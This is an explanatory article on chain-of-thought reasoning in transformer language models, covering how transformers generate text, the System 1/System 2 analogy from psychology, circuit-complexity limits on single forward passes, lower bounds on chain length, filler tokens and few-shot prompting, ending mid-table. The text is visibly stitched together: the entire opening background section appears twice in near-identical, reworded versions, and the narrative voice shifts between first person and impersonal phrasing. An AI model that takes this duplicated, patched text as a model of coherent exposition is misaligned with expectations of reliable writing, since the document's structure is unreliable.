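# Chain-of-Thought and System 2 Reasoning in Transformer Models: Mechanisms, Open Technical Questions and Forecasts

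## Transformers, System 1 and System 2: the background

Nearly all large language models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are transformers, a type of neural network. They produce text by predicting one small piece at a time. They solve many more problems if they first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought (CoT). Since 2024, developers have trained models specifically to do this. People in the field often describe the change using terms from psychology, where System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking.

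### How a transformer writes text

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The first transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), used 512 numbers per token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts: self-attention, which lets the vector at one position take in information from the vectors at other positions, and a feed-forward network, which then transforms each vector separately. In a language model, a mask stops each position from using information from later positions.

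At the top of the stack the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. One such run from bottom to top is a forward pass. *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) sets out the task as a series of predictions, the first word, then the second given the first, and so on, which makes the probability of a whole text a product:

$$p(w_{1:N}) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(w_n \mid w_{1:n-1})$$

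To generate text, the software picks a token (the most probable one, or one drawn at random according to the probabilities), appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The mask prevents a new token from changing the vectors of earlier tokens, so the software can store those vectors and compute only the ones for the new position.

Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model, and it is the same for hard and easy tokens. A longer prompt adds computation, but the extra work within each layer runs in parallel, so it does not increase the number of operations that can run one after another. If the model has to answer at once, a calculation in which each step depends on the previous one must fit into the available layers. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Show Your Work* that this limit partly explains why GPT-3, OpenAI's large model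 of 2020, had trouble adding numbers of more than three digits.

A model can get around the limit by writing down partial results. What the last layer computes at one position can return to the first layer only as a token in the text. Once the model has written a partial result, it runs through all its layers again with that result as part of its input.

Developers train these models in stages, none of which adds layers to the model. Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely.

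### System 1 and System 2 in psychology

Since the 1970s, psychologists have proposed various versions of a distinction between two kinds of thinking. Keith Stanovich introduced the labels System 1 and System 2, and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, made them famous in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 covers automatic mental events, such as a chess master seeing a strong move, and System 2 covers effortful ones. *Of 2 Minds*, the book's first chapter as reprinted in *Scientific American*, illustrates the difference with 2 + 2 and 17 × 24. The answer to 2 + 2 comes to mind automatically, but to get 17 × 24 most people have to follow a procedure they learned in school and remember partial products (340 and 68, say) until they reach 408. Their pupils widen as they work, and it would be unsafe to do the calculation while turning left through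 traffic.

In a 2012 talk, *Two Systems in the Mind*, Kahneman called System 1 and System 2 "fictitious characters" and said he did not think the brain contains two such systems. He apologised to his colleagues for using the terms, but kept them because people find it easier to think about agents than about abstract types. He regarded a sentence like "System 2 calculates products" as a description, not an explanation. Likewise, calling a model a System 2 thinker does not explain how it gets its answers.

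A stricter version exists. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, were answering critics who considered such theories vague and thought that a single kind of process could explain the data. They gave up the "System" labels, which wrongly suggest exactly two systems in the brain, and went back to Type 1 and Type 2 processes. They also cut a long list of attributes down to the few that they regard as defining:

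- A Type 1 process is autonomous. It runs whenever its trigger appears, and it does not need working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about.
- A Type 2 process does need working memory. It supports what they call cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep a supposition apart from what one believes to be true, without which nobody could reason about hypothetical cases.

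Evans and Stanovich treat the other features usually listed (fast or slow, parallel or serial, unconscious or conscious, biased or correct) as correlates that often but not always accompany Type 1 or Type 2 processing. They consider it a fallacy to assume that fast thinking must be Type 1, and another to assume that Type 1 processes cause all errors while Type 2 processes always give correct answers. In their view, a Type 1 process supplies a default answer, which Type 2 reasoning may override.

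### Where the analogy fits and where it breaks

Writers on AI mostly use the looser version. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, classes an immediate answer as System 1 and step-by-step methods as System 2. The comparison partly fits, because a model that writes before it answers works serially, takes longer, and relies on stored intermediate results. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) compares the model's text to a notepad, since each new token depends on the question and on everything the model has written so far.

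They also tested the comparison with puzzles that psychologists use to elicit intuitive but wrong answers. In a typical puzzle, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The intuitive answer is 30 days, but the correct one is 59. On 150 such puzzles, a late version of GPT-3 gave the intuitive answer 80% of the time and the correct one 5% of the time, compared with 55% and 38% for people. When the researchers added a line telling the model to use algebra, it wrote out steps every time. Intuitive answers fell to 29% and correct ones rose to 28%, while other errors rose from 15% to 43%. Writing out steps therefore reduced intuitive answers, as System 2 is supposed to, but replaced them with faulty calculations more often than with correct answers.

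In November 2025, a group led by Evelina Fedorenko, a cognitive scientist at MIT, reported in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* that the length of a reasoning model's chain of thought predicts how long people spend on the same problems. This holds both for individual problems within a task and for differences between tasks. Some researchers doubt that the match is evidence about the underlying computation, since a model might just write more about some problems. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran two open-weight OpenAI models at three settings of reasoning effort and found that the match with human times did not vary with the setting. I think these results show only that many of the same problems are hard for both people and models, since two quite different procedures could produce that pattern.

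## Transformers, System 1 and System 2: the background

Nearly all large language models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are transformers, a type of neural network. They produce text by predicting one small piece at a time. They solve many more problems if they first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought (CoT). Since 2024, developers have trained models specifically to do this. People in the field often describe the change with terms from psychology, where System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking.

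### How a transformer writes text

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The first transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), used 512 numbers per token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Self-attention lets the vector at one position take in information from the vectors at other positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. In a language model, a mask stops every position from drawing on the positions after it.

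At the top of the stack the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. One such run from bottom to top is a forward pass. *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) sets out the task as a series of predictions, the first word, then the second given the first, and so on, which makes the probability of a whole text a product:

$$p(w_{1:N}) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(w_n \mid w_{1:n-1})$$

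To generate text, the software picks a token (the most probable one, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The mask prevents a new token from changing the vectors of earlier tokens, so the software can store those vectors and compute only the new token's.

Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model, and every token passes through the same number, however hard it is. A longer prompt adds computation, but each layer does that extra work in parallel, so the number of steps that can follow one another stays the same. If the model has to answer at once, a calculation in which each step depends on the one before must fit into the available layers. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) suggested that models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had trouble adding numbers of more than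 three digits partly because they could not use more computation on harder sums before answering.

A model can get around the limit by writing down partial results. What the last layer computes at one position can return to the first layer only as a token in the text. Once the model has written a partial result, it can run through all its layers again with that result as part of its input.

Developers train these models in stages, none of which changes the number of layers. Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely.

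### System 1 and System 2 in psychology

Since the 1970s, psychologists have proposed many versions of a distinction between two kinds of thinking. The labels System 1 and System 2 come from Keith Stanovich, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made them famous in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 covers automatic mental events and System 2 covers effortful ones. Kahneman illustrates the difference with two arithmetic problems in *Of 2 Minds*, *Scientific American*'s reprint of the book's first chapter. The answer to 2 + 2 comes to mind automatically, as a strong move does to a chess master. To work out 17 × 24, most people have to follow a procedure they learned in school and remember partial products (such as 340 and 68) until they reach 408. Their pupils widen while they do this, and they can't safely do it while turning left through traffic.

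In a 2012 talk, *Two Systems in the Mind*, Kahneman called System 1 and System 2 "fictitious characters"; he did not think the brain contains two such systems. He apologised for the usage but kept it because people find it easier to think about agents than about abstract types. He regarded a sentence like "System 2 calculates products" as a description, not an explanation. Likewise, calling a model a System 2 thinker does not explain how it gets its answers.

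A stricter version exists. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, were answering critics who considered such theories vague and thought that a single kind of process could explain the data. They gave up the "System" labels, which wrongly suggest exactly two systems in the brain, and went back to speaking of Type 1 and Type 2 processes. They also cut a long list of attributes down to the few that they regard as defining:

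- A Type 1 process is autonomous. It runs whenever its trigger appears, and it does not need working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about.
- A Type 2 process does need working memory. It supports what they call cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep a supposition apart from what one believes to be true, without which nobody could reason about hypothetical cases.

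Evans and Stanovich consider the other features usually listed (fast or slow, parallel or serial, unconscious or conscious, biased or correct) to be correlates that often but not always accompany each type. They reject as fallacies the claims that fast thinking must be Type 1, and that Type 1 processes cause all errors while Type 2 processes always give correct answers. In their view, a Type 1 process supplies a default answer, which Type 2 reasoning may or may not override.

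### Where the analogy fits and where it breaks

Writers on AI mostly use the looser version. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, classifies an immediate answer as System 1 and step-by-step methods as System 2. The comparison is partly apt, because a model that writes before it answers works serially, takes longer, and relies on stored intermediate results. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) compares the model's text to a notepad, since each new token depends on the question and on everything the model has written so far.

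They also tested the comparison on 150 puzzles like those psychologists use to elicit tempting wrong answers. One asks when a cave was half full if a bat colony doubles daily and fills it in 60 days. The tempting answer is 30 days and the correct one is 59. A late version of GPT-3 gave the tempting answer 80% of the time and the correct one 5% of the time, compared with 55% and 38% for people. When the researchers added a line about using algebra, the model wrote out steps every time. Tempting answers fell to 29% and correct ones rose to 28%, but other errors rose from 15% to 43%. Writing out steps therefore reduced snap answers, as System 2 is supposed to, but miscalculations replaced them more often than correct answers did.

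In November 2025, a group led by Evelina Fedorenko, a cognitive scientist at MIT, reported in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* that the length of a reasoning model's chain of thought predicts how long people take to solve the same problems. This held both for individual problems within a task and for differences between tasks. Some researchers doubt that the match reflects anything about the underlying computation, since a model might just be wordier about some problems. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) ran two OpenAI models at three settings of reasoning effort and found that the match with human times did not vary with the setting. The safest interpretation is that many of the same problems take more effort for both people and models, which could be true even if they solve them in quite different ways.

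The analogy is weakest at the level of mechanism. A transformer produces every token with the same kind of forward pass through the same layers, whether it is giving an immediate answer or is halfway through a long derivation. It has no second process, so what looks like System 2 is a long series of automatic steps, each taking the output of the earlier ones as input. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) accordingly calls the parallel "functional rather than mechanistic".

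Fast answers can also be correct. When Hagendorff and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer without explanation, it still solved 88% of the puzzles, compared with 95% when it could write freely. These models are old, but the result illustrates why Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to equate fast thinking with error.

Models also differ from humans in memory. Human working memory is very small, and its limits shape Type 2 thinking, whereas a model's text can run to many thousands of tokens and does not fade, which makes it more like notes on paper than working memory. It is harder to judge whether models have cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep supposition separate from belief. A model can write "suppose x is negative" and continue on that assumption, but the text alone does not show that the model separates the two internally, or even that the written steps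 produced the answer.

In people, difficulty or surprise triggers System 2, which can then override System 1. A user or developer often chooses how much a model reasons beforehand. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in 2025, narrowed this difference somewhat with a router that selects a model according to the difficulty of the task.

Another objection is that language models are entirely associative. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) makes a version of this objection, stating that these models lack an explicit symbolic architecture of the System 2 kind. How much this matters depends on the theory. The objection has force under Steven Sloman's 1996 account (summarised in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026), which contrasts an associative system with a rule-based one that works on symbols. Evans and Stanovich, however, treat rule-following as only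 a correlate of System 2 processing. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* also acknowledges that newer models have become better at logic puzzles without such an architecture.

### From algebra rationales to reasoning models

Research on training models to write out their steps is as old as the transformer. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, released about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a written rationale. They trained a recurrent network, the usual architecture for text at the time, to write the rationale before choosing an option. The network could compute the numbers in the rationale using 22 built-in operations, such as addition and factorials. It chose correctly 36.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options, and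 most of the problems it solved needed only one or two operations. Ordinary networks that learned from the same rationales without the built-in operations scored between 20% and 21%, so in networks of that size, rationales alone did not measurably improve accuracy over guessing.

Transformers did better in 2021, when Nye and colleagues trained them to write intermediate work into what they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57 the model would write that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 plus the carry gives 8, and only then 86. The researchers trained models of up to a billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers) on sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned to add, and they carried some of the skill over to sums of nine and ten digits. Models without one failed at every size. Results on other tasks were less dramatic:

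| Task | Training | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating polynomials | Four examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Evaluating polynomials | Fine-tuning | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Predicting the output of simple synthetic programs | Fine-tuning | 20% | 41.5% |

The method could also reduce accuracy. On human-written Python programs, the scratchpad model got 5% right and the direct model got 10% with only 374 training tasks. More training data, including programs the model had generated, improved the scratchpad results.

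In 2022, researchers at Google got models to write out their steps without any extra training by putting worked examples into the prompt, a method known as chain-of-thought prompting. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, which performed comparably at lower cost. A month later, OpenAI described its new GPT-4.5 as its last model without a chain of thought. By 2026, reasoning was a standard feature of leading models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let users adjust how much a model reasons.

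Researchers have followed much of this progress on three mathematics tests, in which every problem has a definite answer that a marker can check:

- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each of which takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH contains 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, at five levels of difficulty.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong high-school students, with 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

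### Three claims that people run together

People often conflate claims about machine reasoning that need quite different evidence. One is that a transformer can be made to reason step by step. A good demonstration is enough to establish this, and the scratchpad experiments supplied one. Among models with the same architecture, trained on the same sums, only those that wrote out their work learned to add.

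The claim that such reasoning is dependable and general is much stronger, and high scores on a familiar kind of problem do not establish it. Testing it requires measuring how often the model fails, how fast failures grow as problems get longer, and how the model performs on problems unlike those in training. The format itself gives reasons for doubt. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that a scratchpad preserves intermediate results but does not check the steps between them, so an error can carry through to everything that follows. The GPT-3 model that wrote out its algebra every time but was right only 28% of the time showed that such reasoning can be elicited, but it was far from dependable.

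A forecast is a claim that machine reasoning will reach a stated level by a stated date. Assessing one requires a definition of that level, a way to measure it, and a view about the rate of progress, which neither a demonstration nor a reliability figure from today's models can provide. Sceptics can also confuse these kinds of claim. A model's failure at ten-digit addition is evidence about its reliability, but it does not show that the model cannot reason in steps, and it shows even less about what its successors will do in three years.

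## Why writing out intermediate steps adds computing power

Researchers in computational complexity, the field that classifies problems by the time, memory or hardware needed to solve them, have proved limits on what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute in one forward pass. They have also proved how much more it can compute when it writes out intermediate steps. These theorems mostly describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and some depend on unproven conjectures.

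### The ceiling on one forward pass

The theorems compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates, without loops, that turn input bits into an output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its input. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. Gates that do not depend on one another can work at the same time, so depth corresponds to running time on a machine with as many processors as it needs.

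TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve at constant depth, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. Many simple counters working in parallel can solve such a problem in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input. For example, a circuit can find the median of a list by comparing all pairs of numbers at once, then picking the number that has half of the others below it.

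Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one forward pass can compute only functions in TC0. They assumed that the model's numbers have O(log n) bits of precision, where n is the input length. That is enough to store any token's position, but far too little to pack a long input into a single vector. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, outline such proofs, which construct a small circuit for each operation in a layer and join these circuits together. Attention averages over up to n positions, which requires threshold gates, but each layer still needs only constant depth, and so does any fixed number of layers.

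If precision stays at a constant number of bits as the input grows, the ceiling drops to AC0, the class that remains when circuits have no threshold gates. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved this for a model that rounds after every addition, as real hardware does. AC0 circuits cannot determine whether a long string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Theorists mostly assume logarithmic precision, even though real models use a constant 16 or 32 bits, because a constant number of bits eventually prevents a model from spreading its attention evenly over the input. The difference matters less at practical lengths, since 16 bits can already number 65,536 positions.

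Merrill and Sabharwal attribute this limit to the parallelism that makes transformers practical to train at scale. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits. If TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, then no transformer can exactly solve every system of linear equations in one pass. They note that the result applies only to large enough inputs, so a transformer might still handle small cases easily. They also note that it does not cover a model that reads its own output.

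### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone makes n swaps, each between two cups. The model receives the list of swaps and must say where each cup ends up. If the row starts as ABCDE, swapping positions 1 and 3 gives CBADE, and then swapping positions 3 and 5 gives CBEDA. The same swaps in the opposite order give EBADC. Because the order matters, the model cannot just count how often each swap occurs, whereas counting the turns would be enough if someone turned a coin over n times and asked which side was up.

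Mathematicians call this composing permutations of five items. It belongs to NC1, the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs and the depth grows with the logarithm of n. Logarithmic depth is enough because a circuit can merge swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while it merges 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on, and each round of merging halves the number that remain. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, but it eventually exceeds the number of layers in a transformer, which is fixed.

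No one has found a way to solve the problem at constant depth, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. In 1986 David Barrington proved that the problem is complete for NC1, which means that very shallow circuits can translate any problem in NC1 into a question about five cups. (He allowed any rearrangement at each move, but at most four swaps reproduce any rearrangement, so his result also holds when only swaps are allowed.) A constant-depth threshold circuit for the cups would therefore make TC0 equal to NC1. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but no one has proved it. The argument needs at least five cups, because rearrangements of fewer cups can be broken down into stages within which order does not matter.

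The conjecture implies only that no fixed number of layers is enough for every number of swaps. A model with a few dozen layers might in principle still track a thousand swaps without writing out intermediate steps, if its layers had learned to merge the swaps in pairs.

The problem becomes easy if the model writes down the arrangement after each swap. It then needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap on the list to produce the next arrangement. There are 120 possible arrangements and 10 possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every case. The thousandth step is no harder than the first, apart from finding the right place in the list.

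Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the general version of the task, in which each move can rearrange all five items. Without written steps, the models mostly scored about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five items, but with steps they solved the task well. To test whether the steps helped simply by giving the models more information during training, the researchers also trained models to predict the same intermediate arrangements without feeding those predictions back in as input. These models did not solve the task well either. Results were similar for repeated squaring modulo a prime and for evaluating a circuit, two other problems that theorists consider inherently serial. On addition modulo 7, which is in TC0, shallow models did well at moderate lengths without reading their own steps, although steps still helped on longer inputs.

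### How much a given number of steps adds

In a later paper, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, related the number of written steps to the time and memory of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols one cell at a time on a tape. Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens on inputs of length n. They proved that

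$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

$$\mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2+n^2)$$

So t written steps are enough to do whatever a Turing machine does in t steps. In the other direction, a Turing machine can reproduce anything the transformer does with memory proportional to t + log n, or in time proportional to t² + n² (the tilde means ignoring logarithmic factors). Combined with the results of Li and colleagues, this gives the following picture for models with logarithmic precision:

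| Written steps on an input of length n | What the transformer can solve | Conjecture needed to show a gain over one pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | – |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 | No gain |
| Proportional to n | Every regular language, including the cup problem | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | TC0 ≠ P |

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise in one reading. Tracking the cups takes 120 states, one for each arrangement.

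Logarithmic chains add so little because a circuit can try all of them in parallel. If each token is a single bit, a chain of T tokens has 2^T possible texts, and when T is log n, that is only n. A constant-depth circuit can check all n texts at once, find the one in which each token is what the model would have generated, and output the answer. A chain of n tokens has 2^n possible texts, which is far too many to check this way. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

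A transformer that writes out a number of steps proportional to n² can determine whether a path leads from one point of a directed network to another. Under standard conjectures, a transformer cannot do this in a single pass. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve every problem in P, but Merrill and Sabharwal think running a large model that many times is likely to be intractable in practice.

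In the proof that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the transformer has no tape to write on, only a text log of what the machine did at each step. To find the symbol in the current cell, the model adds up all past movements along the tape to get the current position, finds the most recent step at which the machine was in that position, and reads the symbol the machine wrote there. Attention is well suited to this kind of lookup, but it computes averages, so the same position appears as a different fraction at different points in the text. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a "layer-norm hash", which rescales the numbers so that equal positions match exactly.

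Li and colleagues used a different construction, in which T written tokens simulate any circuit with T gates. Each token is the output of one gate. Attention retrieves the gate's inputs from the question or from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network computes the output. A gate deep in the circuit is no harder to compute than a shallow one, because the model can read the values it has already written as input. Before either paper, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, had applied circuit complexity to specific tasks, such as evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving linear equations. They showed that transformers of constant size can solve these tasks by writing out a derivation.

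All of these constructions idealise the model somewhat. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that an attention head divides its attention equally among the positions it selects and gives none to the rest, that a position does not attend to itself, and that the model can normalise a chosen part of a vector. Their upper limits hold without these assumptions. Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length and store the circuit's wiring in the vectors that mark positions. Some of the idealisation has turned out to be unnecessary. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention and logarithmic precision can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the length of their chains.

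The dependence on conjectures is harder to remove. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has even ruled out that TC0 equals P. If they are equal, one pass is as powerful, in terms of these classes, as a chain with polynomially many steps. The evidence for a gain is stronger at constant precision, because the cup problem is provably outside AC0. A constant-precision model therefore cannot solve it in one pass at every length, but it can if it writes n steps.

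### The shortest chain that works

Long chains take a lot of computation, so it matters whether a shorter one would do. *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) studies a task in which the input is a list of n numbers, each between 1 and n. The task is to read the first entry, jump to the entry it names, and continue for t jumps. Writing down each number on the way takes t steps. The paper proves that a single-layer transformer cannot use fewer, even with more attention heads, once the list is long enough. Similarly, finding the position of the k-th 1 in a string of bits takes k steps. Both results assume hard attention, in which each head takes information from only the best-matching position. They also depend on the model having one layer, since a deeper model could make several jumps in one pass.

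Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, extended this kind of result to any fixed number of layers. They proved that the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the input for four tasks:

- parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones;
- computing the middle digit of a product;
- finding the median of a list;
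- finding out whether a directed network contains a path between two points.

The argument for parity starts by fixing a small fraction of the input bits, chosen to draw the model's hard-attention heads away from the rest. Everything the model computes at any position then depends on only a limited number of the remaining bits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing a few more bits determines every token in the chain, including the answer, while most of the input is still free to vary. But flipping any free bit changes the parity, so the answer must be wrong for some inputs.

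They also proved that, for any task a finite-state machine can do, a hard-attention transformer needs either no steps or a number of steps that grows in proportion to the input length. The cup problem needs the growing number because it lies outside AC0. Writing one arrangement per swap is therefore within a constant factor of the shortest possible chain, and this result does not depend on any conjecture. In experiments on parity with up to 500 bits, Amiri and colleagues found that trained models still succeeded when the chain kept only about every third step, but not when it was much sparser. A better algorithm can shorten the chain more than skipping steps does. The school method for multiplying two N-digit numbers takes about N² steps, but they constructed a chain of about N log N steps.

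I don't think these bounds apply directly to deployed models, because they concern the worst case and assume hard attention. Without intermediate steps, a hard-attention transformer can solve only problems in AC0, so it is weaker than the models in the table above. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether more realistic attention would allow much shorter chains that a model could also learn.

### Filler tokens add width but not depth

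If the extra forward passes are what helps, a model might do as well writing any text at all. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) tested this by replacing the chain of thought with meaningless filler such as dots. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, reports that the models could still solve complex reasoning tasks. It concludes that the meaning of the steps may matter less than the computing time they add.

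In theory, filler dots let a model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence. Each dot adds a position at which every layer can compute something. But because the dots are known in advance, the software could feed them all in at once and run a single pass, so the longest chain of dependent operations is still set by the number of layers. A meaningful token extends that chain because it is chosen using the top layer's output and then fed back into the bottom layer.

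*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that transformers with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Filler can therefore help a model that could not otherwise solve every problem in TC0, but it cannot take the model beyond TC0. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that the limit at constant precision is again AC0, and that such results hold under several other design choices. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed transformer cannot solve the cup problem at every length, even with a polynomial number of filler tokens.

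Amiri and colleagues found an even larger gap for parity under hard attention. The number of real steps needed grows in proportion to the input length, while the number of dots needed grows faster than any polynomial. In their experiments, adding dots did little to help trained models solve longer inputs. Gaining serial depth without writing text requires a different architecture, such as one that loops through its layers. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes looped models as at least as powerful as a deterministic chain of thought with the same number of iterations.

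### Steps also make problems easier to learn

Added computing power may not fully explain why intermediate steps help, because they may also help with questions that a model could answer in a single pass. *Why think step by step?* (2023) gives the example of a model asked for the climate of France's capital. The model would probably do better if it first wrote that the capital is Paris, even though it already had this information and a deep network can easily do two lookups in one pass.

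The paper's explanation is that training data are local: texts tend to mention together things that are closely related. Many texts connect France with Paris and many connect Paris with an oceanic climate, but fewer connect the country directly with the climate of its capital. A model can estimate the common pairings well and the rare one badly. Writing the intermediate step lets it replace a poor direct estimate with two good ones:

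$$P(\text{climate} \mid \text{country}) = \sum_{\text{capital}} P(\text{capital} \mid \text{country})\, P(\text{climate} \mid \text{capital})$$

This works as long as the country tells one nothing more about the climate once one knows the capital.

Parity is in TC0, and theorists have constructed transformers that compute it in one pass. *Opening the Black Box* lists parity among the problems that constant-depth transformers cannot solve, which is wrong for models with logarithmic precision. In practice, however, transformers consistently fail to learn parity on long inputs unless they can write out intermediate steps.

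Amiri and colleagues explain this with a 2024 result by Hahn and Rofin about sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity's sensitivity equals the length of the input. Hahn and Rofin showed that a transformer can represent such a function on long inputs only if its weights are so finely tuned that a small change ruins the result, and training tends not to produce such weights. If the model writes the running parity after each bit, each new token depends on only two others, the last parity and the next bit, and the weights no longer need such fine tuning.

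In a harder version of the task, the model must compute the parity of a hidden subset of the bits, which it has to identify from examples. With 30 bits there are more than a billion possible subsets. Partial progress doesn't help, because if the bits are random, knowing all but one of the relevant bits still gives only a 50% chance of guessing the answer. Several groups, including Kim and Suzuki (2024), have proved that supplying intermediate steps during training helps with this version. Amiri and colleagues caution that the argument does not readily extend to ordinary parity, where the relevant set is always the whole input.

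Abbe and colleagues (2024) proposed a more general measure, the globality degree, which is roughly the number of input tokens a model must consider together to learn anything about the answer. Tasks with a high degree should be hard to learn directly, and a good scratchpad breaks them into steps with a low degree each. Amiri and colleagues consider this promising, but say the resulting lower bounds are still largely conjectural outside special cases.

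A theorem that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them. For example, some weights compute parity in a single pass, but training usually misses them. The upper limits do apply to trained models that fit the assumptions, because they cover every possible setting of the weights. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a forum post about whether language models can reason in general, rightly concludes from Merrill and Sabharwal's work on chains of thought that one cannot dismiss general reasoning as impossible for the architecture, but that a model trained to predict text may not learn it. The successful experiments don't settle this, because Li and colleagues and Amiri and colleagues designed the intermediate steps themselves and trained their models to reproduce them, whereas a model facing a new problem has to work out which steps to write.

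## Eliciting reasoning with prompts

Chain-of-thought prompts change the text around the question without changing the model's parameters. Developers now train models to write out steps unprompted, so these prompts are mainly useful for showing what a model can do before it is trained to reason.

### Worked examples in the prompt

A few-shot prompt puts several solved examples before the question, and the model continues the pattern. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the working to each example. A prompt in their style, cut to one example, might look like this:

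> Question: A shop has 4 boxes of 6 pens and sells 5 pens. How many pens are left? Answer: 4 boxes of 6 pens is 24 pens. 24 − 5 = 19. The answer is 19. Question: [the new problem] Answer:

A standard few-shot prompt would give only "The answer is 19" after the first question. The researchers wrote eight worked examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five sets of maths word problems. On GSM8K, the effect depended heavily on the size of the model (OpenAI had not confirmed the GPT-3 sizes):

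| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% |
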